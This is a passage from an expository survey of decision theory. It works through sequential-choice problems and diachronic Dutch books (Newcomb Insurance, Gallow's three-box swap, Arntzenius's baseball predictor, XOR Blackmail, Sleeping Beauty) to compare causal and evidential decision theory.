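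| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 | $115 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 | −$15 |

Taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong brings $50 more than taking one box and betting that she was right, whatever she predicted. One-boxing and betting on her accuracy is therefore the worse sequence by the test of certain shortfall. But people who do this average 0.95 × $125 + 0.05 × (−$75), or $115, while people who two-box and bet against her average 0.05 × $175 + 0.95 × (−$25), or −$15. Two-boxing and betting against her is therefore worse by $130 when the sequences are compared by evidential expected value.

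### How CDT leads to a dominated sequence

A follower of CDT can work out what to do by starting with the bet. By then his choice of boxes is in the past, so under both theories he can treat it as evidence of what she predicted. If c is his credence that she was right, betting that she was right is worth 100c − 75 dollars and betting that she was wrong is worth 75 − 100c. He should therefore bet that she was right if c is above 0.75. At 0.95, that bet is worth $20 and the other −$20.

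He can foresee this when he chooses his boxes. Let p be his credence that she predicted one-boxing. Taking one box then has a causal expected value of 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75 dollars, and taking both boxes gets him $25 whatever she predicted. CDT recommends one box if p is above 0.5 and both boxes if it is below. Either choice is ratifiable, because expecting to take one box raises p to 0.95 and expecting to take both lowers it to 0.05.

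If he takes one box, he ends up with $50 less than he would have had by two-boxing and betting against the predictor. This result can't favour EDT over CDT, since EDT recommends the same sequence. The result counts more against CDT if he takes both boxes. He is then certain to get $25, when taking one box and betting against the predictor would have guaranteed him $75. No choice of probabilities could reverse that comparison. Still, he has not lost any money, only won less than he could have.

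Ahmed concludes that the principle behind two-boxing is "completely unmotivated". An evidentialist can reject it for both single choices and sequences, on the grounds that doing worse in every possible state of the world matters only when the agent's choices are no evidence about which state is actual. A causalist who keeps the principle for single choices needs a different reason to reject it for sequences.

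### What the agent controls

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that the principle is attractive for single choices because an agent should do as well as he can in his present situation. In his view, this is no reason to apply the principle to a sequence, because the agent directly controls only his present act, not the sequence as a whole.

Schwarz compares this to the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. A defector may know this, but it is no objection to his choice, because he could not have made the other person cooperate. Paul Weirich gives a similar reply in his review of Ahmed's book. He thinks a sequence is rational if each choice in it is, because an agent directly controls his present options but only indirectly controls a sequence.

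Suppose that the predictor expected one-boxing, and that the agent takes one box, bets that she was right and collects $125. He would have got $175 only if he had changed both choices. If he had taken both boxes, he would still have bet that she was right and got only $25. If he had changed only his bet, he would have got $75. Schwarz therefore denies that the agent, when he comes to bet, should regret having taken one box.

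This reply seems to protect the dominance argument in the original Newcomb's problem, where a single choice determines whether the agent gets the extra $1,000. However, Ahmed's case shows that causalists can appeal to a better alternative only if the agent knows of it and could bring it about by the choice he is making now.

The comparison with the Prisoners' Dilemma is imperfect, as Schwarz recognises, because the two prisoners want different things. In Newcomb Insurance, the agent wants the same thing throughout and learns nothing unexpected between his choices. Yet if he made both choices at once, CDT would not let him settle on one-boxing and betting that the predictor was right, because if he expected to do this, two-boxing and betting against her would look better. If he makes the choices a minute apart, CDT may recommend one-boxing and then betting that she was right. Schwarz accepts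 this difference, because only someone who makes both choices at once controls both.

Schwarz also describes a variant in which the agent does worse if he can choose a whole plan in advance. The predictor is infallible about the agent's choices, but the agent may now toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take, and she cannot foresee how it will land. If he could plan in advance, the only ratifiable plan would be to toss the coin and bet that she was wrong. This brings an average of $125 if the opaque box is full and $25 if it is empty. According to Schwarz, the two cases are equally likely, so the plan is worth $75. If the agent instead makes the two choices separately, he can take one box and bet that she was right. He is then sure of $125, because the predictor is certain to have filled the box.

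That verdict depends on Schwarz's preferred version of CDT. When several acts are ratifiable, he recommends the one with the highest expected value for someone who expects to perform it. In the original Newcomb Insurance, this rule favours one-boxing over two-boxing, so an agent who follows it never ends up with the certain $25.

### A sure loss from a button

In Psycho Insurance, a related case of Ahmed's, followers of CDT may actually lose money. An agent can press a button, which costs him $1 if a predictor expected him to press it and wins him $1 if she did not. He may then bet that she was right, which wins him 50 cents if she was and costs him $1.50 if she was not:

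| | She predicted pressing | She predicted not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press and do not bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Do not press, but bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Do neither | $0 | $0 |

If he is more than 75% confident that she was right, he will bet. Pressing the button therefore leaves him with −$0.50 whatever she predicted. If he starts with a credence of 0.7 that she predicted pressing, not pressing is worth 0.7 × (−$1.50) + 0.3 × $0.50, or −$0.90, which is worse than the −$0.50 from pressing. By those credences he should press, although he could have done nothing and kept his 50 cents. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book. Schwarz answers that the agent's credence should not stay at 0.7 while he deliberates. Both pressing and not pressing appear to be ratifiable, but not pressing is better for someone who expects not to press, so Schwarz's version of CDT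 recommends not pressing and avoids the loss. A more permissive version, which accepts any ratifiable act, may allow the agent to press and lose 50 cents. Schwarz counts this as a reason to prefer his own version.

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces guaranteed losses of this kind to the fact that CDT treats present acts differently from past ones. Ahmed thinks the mistake is to give the agent a special perspective on his own acts, from which he disregards connections that an observer can see.

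### Three boxes and a swap

A follower of CDT can escape the loss in Psycho Insurance by choosing the better of two ratifiable acts. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes a case in which this does not help. An agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor has put $100 in one of them and a bill for $100 in another, according to which box she expected him to end up with:

| | She predicted A | She predicted B | She predicted C |
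|---|---|---|---|
| End up with A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| End up with B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| End up with C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

She is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10% of the time. After the agent picks a box, but before he receives it, an assistant offers to swap it for the next one for $60. He can swap A for B, B for C, or C for A, but can no longer get the remaining box.

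Suppose he picked A, and let a be his credence that he will keep it. His credence that the predictor expected A is then 0.8a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.7a, and his credence that she expected B is 0.8 − 0.7a. His credence that she expected C is 0.1. The causal expected values in dollars are:

Keep A: −100(0.8 − 0.7a) + 100 × 0.1 = 70a − 70

Swap A for B: 100(0.1 + 0.7a) − 100 × 0.1 − 60 = 70a − 60

Swapping is better by $10 whatever a is. The same is true if he picked B or C, because the three boxes are arranged symmetrically. Under CDT, he should therefore pay $60 to swap, whichever box he picked.

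Under EDT, he should keep the box he has. If he ends up with a given box, it has an 80% chance of being empty, a 10% chance of containing $100 and a 10% chance of containing the bill, so on average it is worth nothing. Swapping costs $60 and leaves him with a box that is also worth nothing on average.

With an 80% reliable predictor, the follower of CDT has an 80% chance of losing just the $60 fee, a 10% chance of losing $160 and a 10% chance of gaining $40. If the predictor is infallible, the box he ends up with is always empty, so he is sure to lose $60. Gallow explains in a comment on one of Schwarz's posts that keeping A is then worth 100a − 100 dollars and swapping is worth 100a − 60. The advantage of swapping therefore grows to $40.

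The certain shortfall does not depend on how accurate she is. An agent who picks A and swaps it for B could have picked B and kept it, and would then have had the same box and $60 more. Picking B and keeping it is $60 better in every column and has an evidential expected value $60 higher, so the two tests agree here, unlike in Newcomb Insurance.

Knowing about the offer in advance does not protect him. A buyer who foresees a refund in the Adversarial Offer can decline to buy a box, but this agent has to pick one, and CDT will recommend swapping whichever one he picks.

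The assistant's offer gives him a reason to prefer B by removing C from the choice, odd as this may seem. If he is choosing among all three boxes and thinks he is equally likely to take each, they have the same causal expected value. Without C, B has a higher causal expected value than A. By the same reasoning, under CDT he prefers C to B when A is unavailable and A to C when B is unavailable. Gallow repeats an old joke about a man who orders steak instead of chicken, then changes his order to chicken when he hears that the restaurant also has fish.

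Gallow defends CDT against the charge of inconsistency by arguing that C is not an irrelevant alternative. When C is available, the agent has a further reason to prefer A to B, because A is better than C and C is better than B. But he admits that the agent still loses $60.

He also describes an agent who can pay $60 to change the order in which an assistant offers him the boxes. If the agent doesn't pay, the assistant offers him A first, and if he refuses it, he must choose between B and C. He knows he would then choose C, and he prefers A to C, so he takes A. If he pays, the assistant offers him B first, and if he refuses it, he must choose between A and C. He knows he would then choose A, and he prefers B to A, so he takes B. The agent's initial choice is therefore between A for nothing and B for $60, and CDT tells him to pay, although he could have got B for nothing by refusing A and then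 choosing B over C.

These results follow from a weak form of CDT that Gallow accepts, although he rejects orthodox CDT. It says that an agent with two options must choose the one with the higher causal expected value if that option has the higher value whichever of the two he supposes he will choose. Schwarz could deny that CDT recommends buying a box in the Adversarial Offer, because buying one is not ratifiable. That defence is unavailable here, because swapping is ratifiable and keeping the box is not.

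### Separate selves or an unfavourable set-up

The two-boxer's excuse that others had better opportunities also seems to fail. Gallow points out that someone indifferent between A and B, facing the same boxes with the same money in them, would refuse to pay and would do better on average.

Gallow's main defence is that an agent who cannot bind his later self is like a series of separate agents, each facing its own decision. In a tragedy of the commons, people who each act rationally use up a shared resource, for instance by grazing too many animals on a common pasture. He thinks an agent's successive selves can bring about a loss in the same way, so the loss does not show that any of their choices was irrational.

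If this defence is right that a guaranteed shortfall of $60 does not count against CDT, causalists cannot rely on Wells's case with the coin and the light, in which a follower of EDT makes a series of choices that leaves her poorer than a follower of CDT. Gallow accepts this, and adds that supporters of diachronic Dutch books will have to state their arguments more carefully.

Schwarz agrees that the loss does not refute CDT but rejects the comparison with the tragedy of the commons. Herders overgraze a pasture because each cares about his own animals. He argues that this could not happen if they cared only about the total good. The agent's earlier and later selves both want to maximise the same total payoff, so neither gains by making the other worse off.

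Agents who share an aim may still fail to coordinate. In Newcomb Insurance, for example, the agent could sometimes do better only by changing both of his choices. This problem differs from overgrazing, however, and Schwarz seems right that a conflict of interest cannot explain the $60 loss.

He thinks instead that the set-up puts followers of CDT at a disadvantage, as Newcomb's problem does. Suppose the predictor is infallible and two agents have both picked A. She knew that the follower of CDT would swap it for B and that the follower of EDT would keep it, so they face different contents:

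| | A contains | B contains | Keep A | Pay $60 and swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT | −$100 | $0 | −$100 | −$60 |
| Follower of EDT | $0 | $100 | $0 | $40 |

Each of them would end up $40 better off by swapping A than by keeping it. The follower of EDT breaks even because his box was empty, not because he was right to keep it. The second choice, considered alone, is a Newcomb's problem in which followers of CDT start out owing $100. Anyone who defends two-boxing against an infallible predictor therefore has a reason to defend the swap.

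This is less convincing as a defence of the whole sequence. Schwarz concedes that followers of CDT do not, strictly speaking, have worse options at the first stage. When one of them picks A and swaps it for B, the $100 is in C, so he could have got it by picking C and keeping it. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty had no comparable way to get the million.

Schwarz replies that the agent who follows CDT did not cause his box to contain a bill, since the predictor filled it before he chose. CDT also does not recommend his first choice. If he expects to pick A and then swap, picking C looks better, and the same problem arises for every box, so no first choice is ratifiable. The case therefore requires a predictor who can foresee a choice that CDT does not settle. If she could not, all three predictions would be equally likely, A and B would have the same expected value, and paying $60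 to swap would be a mistake under CDT too. Schwarz still finds the swap odder than paying to avoid the Adversarial Offer, because that payment can prevent a foolish purchase, whereas here the agent had no reason to prefer one box to another when he picked.

Schwarz also denies that the agent reverses his preference about swapping. Even before picking a box, he knows the predictor has already predicted whether he will swap. If she expected him to swap, the box he picks will contain a bill to pay and the next one will be empty. If she did not, his box will be empty and the next one will contain $100. Swapping is worth the fee in both cases, so he should favour it from the start.

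Some philosophers deny that an agent's successive selves are as independent as either explanation assumes. They hold that someone who has formed the best plan should normally carry it out, even if departing from it would seem better when a later choice is considered alone. Gallow observes that supporters of EDT and CDT could each adopt or reject this requirement, and that whoever adopts it escapes this kind of objection. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief that support the charges of dynamic inconsistency against EDT and CDT, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar problem.

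## Losses for evidential decision theory

Followers of CDT have lost most of the money in the problems so far. Only Wells's case with the coin and the light has cost a follower of EDT anything, but an earlier case is simpler. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, imagines that two baseball teams, the Yankees and the Red Sox, play each other many times, and that the Yankees win 90% of the games. Before each game, Mary must bet on one of the teams:

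| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Betting on the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or +$0.70. Betting on the Red Sox has an expected value of 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1, or −$0.70. Mary's bet is not evidence about who will win, so both theories recommend betting on the Yankees.

Arntzenius then adds a perfect predictor of the games and of Mary's bets. Just before she bets, the predictor tells her whether she will win or lose.

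### Backing the weaker team

The effect of this announcement is easier to see if the same payoffs are arranged by whether Mary wins her bet:

| | She wins her bet | She loses her bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

If the predictor says Mary will win, EDT values a bet on the Red Sox at $2 and a bet on the Yankees at $1. If he says she will lose, the values are −$1 and −$2. EDT therefore recommends betting on the Red Sox after either announcement. The Red Sox win only one game in ten, so Mary loses an average of 70 cents a game.

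A follower of CDT considers how likely each team is to win, because his bet cannot affect the result. If his credence in a Yankees win is still 0.9 after the announcement, he bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents on average.

To a causalist, Mary makes the same mistake as the student who decided not to study because she would have more fun whether she passed or failed. Which column of the second table applies depends partly on which team Mary backs. EDT usually avoids this mistake by letting the weights vary with the act. Before the announcement, Mary's credence that she will win is 0.9 if she backs the Yankees and 0.1 if she backs the Red Sox. Afterwards it is either 1 for both bets or 0 for both, so the weights no longer vary.

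The average loss of 70 cents does not depend on assuming CDT. It is based on the Yankees' 90% success rate, which Mary accepts, and before the announcement she would forecast the same loss herself. She would therefore pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear the predictor. She expects this loss given her credences before he speaks. Once he has spoken, she is certain what either bet would bring, and thinks that backing the Yankees would leave her a dollar worse off than the other bet.

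A bookmaker could make the loss certain by charging Mary $1.20 to keep the predictor quiet. She would pay and bet on the Yankees, because her expected value would be −$0.50 after the fee, compared with −$0.70 if she listened. She would lose $0.20 if the Yankees won and $3.20 if they lost. If she had kept the $1.20 and still bet on the Yankees, she would have been $1.20 better off in both cases.

Both losses depend on her having to bet. If she could refuse, she would do so whenever the predictor said that any bet she placed would lose, and she would collect $2 whenever he said that she would win. She would never lose money, whereas the buyer in the Adversarial Offer does, even though he can decline.

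CDT's success in this case also depends on Arntzenius's assumption that the follower of CDT has no credences about which team he will back. If he is certain that he will back the Yankees, and the predictor says that he will lose, he must conclude that the Red Sox will win. Under CDT he should then back the Red Sox. But if he expects to back the Red Sox and lose, he must conclude that the Yankees will win. Neither bet is ratifiable after this announcement, just as neither city is in Death in Damascus.

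A bettor who is less certain which team he will back may be unaffected. If he thinks he is equally likely to back either team, both announcements leave his credence in a Yankees win at 0.9. If he applies the causal formula once, without deliberating further, an announcement that he will lose makes him switch only if he was more than about 82% sure of backing the Yankees.

### Ahmed and Price's reply

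Arntzenius uses the example to show that average winnings are no more an argument against CDT than against EDT. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, the preprint of their 2012 paper, make two objections. One is that the example is "subtly incoherent", and it draws on Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that a present act brings about something in the past.

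Mary cannot consistently believe that she is free to make either bet after either announcement, that the predictor is always right, and that her bets make no difference to how often the Yankees win. Suppose a bettor backs the Yankees whenever the predictor says he will win his bet, and the Red Sox whenever the predictor says he will lose it. If the predictor is always right, the Yankees must win every game. But they are supposed to lose one game in ten whatever anyone bets, and before those games any prediction made to this bettor would be false.

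Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong bets. Once Mary knows that she will win, the relevant bets are those people place after hearing that they will win, and among these, bets on the Red Sox earn a dollar more. The same is true of bets people place after hearing that they will lose.

In his book, Ahmed compares this to a medical check-up. In his example, people who have a check-up on Monday are ill that week 90% of the time, and people who skip it are ill 10% of the time. The check-up makes an ill person better off by 1 and a healthy person worse off by 1. People who skip it do much better on average (1.7 against 0.1) because they are mostly healthy. But someone who has been fainting all weekend has good reason to think he is ill, so he should go. The overall averages are irrelevant to him, and Ahmed thinks the same is true for Mary once she has heard the announcement.

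This explains why an evidentialist would not back the Yankees after the announcement, but Mary still loses money. The comparison is also imperfect, because resolving to skip check-ups would not make anyone faint less often, whereas what Mary hears depends on how she bets. Someone who always backs the Yankees hears good news before nine games in ten, and Mary hears it before one in ten.

An evidentialist could answer that Mary cannot change the news once she has heard it, and two-boxers say something very similar about the empty box. But unlike them, Mary cannot add that she never had the chance of a better result, because when she bets on the Red Sox and the Yankees win, a bet on the Yankees would have won her a dollar.

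### A letter about termites

Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares discuss a case called XOR Blackmail that avoids the problem of coherence. ("XOR" is a logician's abbreviation for "exactly one of the two".) A man has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A blackmailer who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how he would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. She sends the letter if exactly one of these statements is true:

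- The house has no termites, and he would pay.
- The house has termites, and he would not pay.

The letter explains all this. Assume for simplicity that her predictions are infallible.

Suppose the letter arrives. If he pays, he has no termites and loses $1,000, but if he refuses, he has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying costs $1,000 and has no effect on whether he has termites.

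The blackmailer can apply her rule whatever the man is disposed to do. If he would pay, she writes only when the house has no termites, and if he would refuse, she writes only when it has them. His disposition does not affect how likely termites are.

Suppose one house in ten has termites. A man who would pay receives the letter 90% of the time, so his policy costs him an average of 0.9 × $1,000, or $900. A man who would refuse pays her nothing. This is an expected loss for EDT. The average again uses credences that both sides accept, in this case the ones the man has before any letter arrives.

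The loss can be made certain in the same way as the one in the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out. Suppose that a postman offers, for $500, to destroy any such letter unread. His offer tells the man nothing about termites. Leaving aside the cost of termites, which is the same whatever the man does, his options are:

| | Termites | No termites | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the postman | −$500 | −$500 | −$500 |
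| Refuse the postman, then pay if a letter comes | $0 | −$1,000 | −$900 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A follower of EDT who expects to keep following it will pay the postman. He loses $500 whether or not he has termites, although he could have refused both payments. He knows all the rules in advance, nobody forces him to trade, and the postman knows no more about the house than he does.

An evidentialist can reuse Ahmed and Price's second objection. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay have no termites and those who refuse do, so those who pay are far better off. But as in Mary's case, the two groups get different news because they are disposed to respond to it differently.

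The evidentialist can also say that the man's only problem is that he cannot commit himself. If he could instruct his bank in advance never to pay blackmailers, EDT would recommend doing so, because it would save him $900 on average. Wells's answer to the same defence applies here. A follower of CDT cannot commit himself either, but he keeps his money.

### Paying not to look

In the previous cases, a message creates a correlation between the agent's act and something the act cannot influence, but in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, information removes such a correlation. The agent can see into both boxes before choosing. If he sees the million, taking both boxes gets him $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If he sees an empty box, taking both gets him $1,000 instead of nothing. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend taking both boxes, so a good predictor will usually have left one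 box empty for an agent who follows either theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a predictor who is right 99% of the time and puts in the million if she expects the agent to take one box on seeing it. By their method, an agent who takes one box if he sees the million and both if he doesn't averages $990,010, while one who always takes both averages $11,000. Followers of EDT and CDT fall equally short of the first policy, but neither theory allows them to carry it out once they have seen the million. Arntzenius calls leaving the extra $1,000 behind insane, and thinks the case shows again that richer people need not be more rational. Ahmed also recommends taking both boxes. He argues that an agent who can see the million should compare himself only with others who can see it, and among them two-boxers get $1,000 more.

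The two theories differ when the agent can choose whether to look. A follower of EDT would pay not to look, as in the variant that Wells mentions. In Arntzenius's version, the transparent box contains $1, the opaque box contains $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. If Mary chooses without looking, EDT values taking one box at $9 and taking both at $2. If she looks, she will take both, which is worth $2 to her beforehand, so she would pay up to $7 to avoid looking.

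If the fee is $6, the main possibilities are these:

| | Opaque box contains $10 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, do not look, take one box | $4 | −$6 |
| Look, take one box | $10 | $0 |
| Look, take both boxes | $11 | $1 |

Paying leaves her $6 worse off than if she had looked for free and taken one box. This shortfall is certain, but she could not have carried out that plan, because under EDT she would have taken both boxes once she had looked. Paying leaves her a dollar better off on average than looking and then taking both boxes. She loses money only if the box is empty, and the chance of that is only 0.1 because she takes one box.

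Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but deny that the original Newcomb's problem proves the point, because other theories, including Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, also recommend one-boxing there.

### Reversals and the money pump

Arntzenius bases his objection to EDT on a principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection. Under this principle, if someone will only gain information, the value she now places on an act should equal the average value she expects to place on it later. To support it, he imagines a friend who shares your beliefs and goals but has extra information that he is not allowed to pass on. You should surely take the friend's advice, and Arntzenius thinks you should trust your better-informed future self for the same reason.

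Mary violates this principle. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, so that her overall credence in the $10 is 0.5. That credence is 0.9 conditional on taking one box. After looking, it will be 1 or 0 whichever act she considers, and on average 0.5. Her values for the two options are:

| | Before looking | Average expected after looking |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, one box | $9 | $5 |
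| EDT, both boxes | $2 | $6 |
| CDT, one box | $5 | $5 |
| CDT, both boxes | $6 | $6 |

Someone who updates by conditionalisation expects their unconditional credences to stay the same on average, so the causal values that depend on those credences also stay the same on average. Credences conditional on an act may not. Arntzenius proves that CDT satisfies the principle, provided that each state is specific enough to fix, together with an act, the outcome or at least its chances.

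He connects these reversals with money pumps, in which a trader charges someone for a series of exchanges that brings him back to where he started. His example is a customer with a standing order for orange juice. Today the customer would pay 10 cents to switch his order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, but tomorrow he will pay 10 cents to switch it back. The stallholder can charge him for both changes, leaving him with his original order and 20 cents less.

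A trader could try the same steps on Mary. Suppose she has an order to take both boxes. Before she looks, he charges her $1 to change it to one box. He then shows her the contents and charges her 50 cents to change it back. She takes both boxes and is $1.50 worse off than if she had left the order alone, whatever the boxes contain.

This works only if the second offer surprises her. If she foresees it, and the predictor has forecast her final order, she has no reason to pay for the first change. Arntzenius accepts that his customer could avoid the loss in the same way, although he still finds the reversal worrying. The refund scheme against CDT fails for this reason too. The offer not to look doesn't depend on surprise, since Mary pays because she foresees what she will do.

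In his book, Ahmed defends such reversals. He says that choosing before knowing what is in the box and choosing afterwards are different problems, so different acts can be rational in each. He thinks the choice Mary will favour after looking should not guide her before she looks, because at that point taking both boxes is still evidence that the opaque box is empty. A critic who objects that she knows in advance what she will favour is assuming that this later preference should already guide her.

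### What each theory pays to avoid

A follower of EDT can also forgo money without learning anything new. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent may take $1 or $100. There is a very small chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she will then need a $1,000 check-up. If she almost always takes $1, then taking $100 is evidence of a cosmic ray. EDT therefore values taking $100 at about −$900, and she takes $1. If she almost always takes $100, the same reasoning favours taking $100. She forgoes $99 only because of what she expects herself to do, and this kind of dependence is more familiar as a problem for CDT.

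Followers of both evidential and causal decision theory can suffer sure losses, so these losses do not distinguish the theories. The man with the termites pays $500 to avoid receiving a letter, and the buyer in the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out pays 20 cents to avoid being offered two boxes. Each could have lost nothing by refusing both this payment and the later one, but he pays because he correctly predicts which choice his theory will later require. In both cases, a critic still has to show that the later choice is irrational.

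Causal and evidential decision theorists both face expected losses too, though these depend on different probabilities. Critics calculate the buyer's average loss of 25 cents from credences conditional on the purchase, which a causalist refuses to use when choosing. They calculate the average loss of $900 for the man with the termites from the credences he had before the letter came, which an evidentialist accepts as a forecast but considers out of date once the letter has arrived.

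Oesterheld and Conitzer would distinguish this case from their own, since the letter is an event that could excuse a change of mind, and they find no such event between Monday and Tuesday in theirs. The excuse is weaker for Mary because she backs the Red Sox after either announcement. She can foresee this before the predictor speaks, just as the buyer can foresee on Monday that he will buy a box.

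CDT does have a difficulty that these cases do not raise for EDT. After paying for a box, the buyer concludes, using the same formula that led him to buy it, that he would have done better to decline. Arntzenius considers this kind of regret, which Egan's shooting example also produces, a serious problem for CDT. The man who pays the blackmailer, by contrast, becomes certain that he has no termites and, by EDT's standard, is still glad that he paid.

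Arntzenius therefore finds both standard theories unsatisfactory and favours deliberational CDT. Kment thinks Newcomb problems support CDT and Ahmed's bets support EDT, so getting all the cases right requires a new account. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, is confident that CDT is wrong but unsure what should replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, in principle, someone could do better than followers of either theory by using CDT on some days and EDT on others. That would require knowing which theory to use on which day, and the amounts won and lost do not provide a rule for choosing between them before the problem is known.

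Conitzer has also constructed a Dutch book against EDT from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which the agent's credences are themselves in dispute.

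## Sleeping Beauty and disputed credences

In the problems so far, causal and evidential theorists have mostly agreed about what the agent believes but disagreed about which of his credences he should use when choosing. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, people also disagree about what the agent should believe. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

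*Thirders* answer 1/3. If the experiment took place many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads. Adam Elga also argued for this answer in 2000 by comparing the three possible wakings. If the coin landed tails, Beauty has no reason to think Monday likelier than Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. The three wakings therefore deserve equal credence. *Halfers* answer 1/2. Lewis argued in 2001 that Beauty already knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking tells her nothing new about the coin. Their credences are:

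| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Several philosophers have tried to settle the dispute over Beauty's credence with diachronic Dutch books. But whether Beauty accepts the bets depends on her decision theory as well as her credence, so these arguments test the two together, and a sure loss could result from a flaw in either.

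### Hitchcock's bets

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, offers a Dutch book in favour of 1/3. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, restates it with small bonuses, so that the intended victim prefers each bet to refusing it. If the bonuses are multiples of 10 cents, Beauty's gains and losses are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$14.80 | +$15.10 |
| Monday bet | +$10.10 | −$9.90 |
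| Tuesday bet | no waking | −$9.90 |
| Total | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

On Sunday, halfers and thirders agree that heads has probability 1/2, so the Sunday bet is worth 15 cents to Beauty and she accepts it. The bookmaker then offers the same bet every time she wakes.

The bookmaker has to offer the bet at every waking because otherwise Beauty could learn something from the offer. Joseph Halpern proposed a book against thirders that breaks this rule. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, she takes another that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails, which is a fair bet for a thirder. She loses $5 either way. But if Beauty knows that the bookmaker makes the second offer only on Mondays, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2 and she refuses. If he also makes the offer on Tuesday, she gains $5 overall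 on tails.

Hitchcock's solution is for the bookmaker to sleep and wake when Beauty does, with his memory erased in the same way, so that he cannot tell the days apart any better than she can. Briggs adds that the bookmaker's knowledge matters less than whether his offers match what Beauty expects, since a bookmaker might mislead someone unwittingly.

Halpern's attempt was natural, because a thirder's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight even though she seems to learn nothing. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that a correct model of the problem makes the thirder's answer consistent with standard Bayesian principles, which would explain why thirders escape such books.

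### Four kinds of Beauty

Suppose Beauty is a halfer who follows CDT. When she wakes, she can influence only the bet in front of her. Accepting it gains her $10.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $9.90 if it landed tails, on top of whatever she wins or loses at her other waking. The expected value of accepting is therefore 10 cents higher than that of refusing (0.5 × $10.10 − 0.5 × $9.90), whatever she expects to do on the other day. She accepts every time and loses $4.70.

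A halfer who follows EDT has the same credence but refuses the waking bet, as Arntzenius pointed out in 2002. She will have the same information and reasons at both tails wakings, so if she accepts now, she can be confident that she accepts both times. Accepting therefore has an evidential expected value of 0.5 × $10.10 − 0.5 × $19.80, or −$4.85. She keeps only the Sunday bet, which is favourable.

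Briggs found another set of bets that catches a thirder who follows EDT:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
| Monday bet | −$19.90 | +$5.10 |
| Tuesday bet | no waking | +$5.10 |
| Total | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

When this Beauty wakes, she gives tails extra weight both by thinking it twice as likely as heads and by expecting to collect $5.10 twice if the coin landed tails. She values the waking bet at 2/3 × $10.20 − 1/3 × $19.90, or about 17 cents, and accepts it.

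The waking bets are worth the following amounts to the four kinds of Beauty, compared with refusing:

| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | +$0.10 | −$7.40 |
| Halfer, EDT | −$4.85 | −$4.85 |
| Thirder, CDT | −$3.23 | −$3.23 |
| Thirder, EDT | −$9.83 | +$0.17 |

The halfer who follows EDT and the thirder who follows CDT refuse both. They always agree about which waking bets to accept, because each gives tails extra weight exactly once. The halfer counts the winnings and losses of both tails wakings, while the thirder doubles the odds of tails. Either way, Beauty accepts a waking bet only if its total payoff over the experiment has a positive expected value by her Sunday credences. Bets that each pass this test cannot together lose money on both heads and tails. Briggs proves this result for any number of possible worlds and wakings, assuming that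 Beauty will choose the same way whenever she has the same information and that her accepting a bet is no evidence about how the coin landed.

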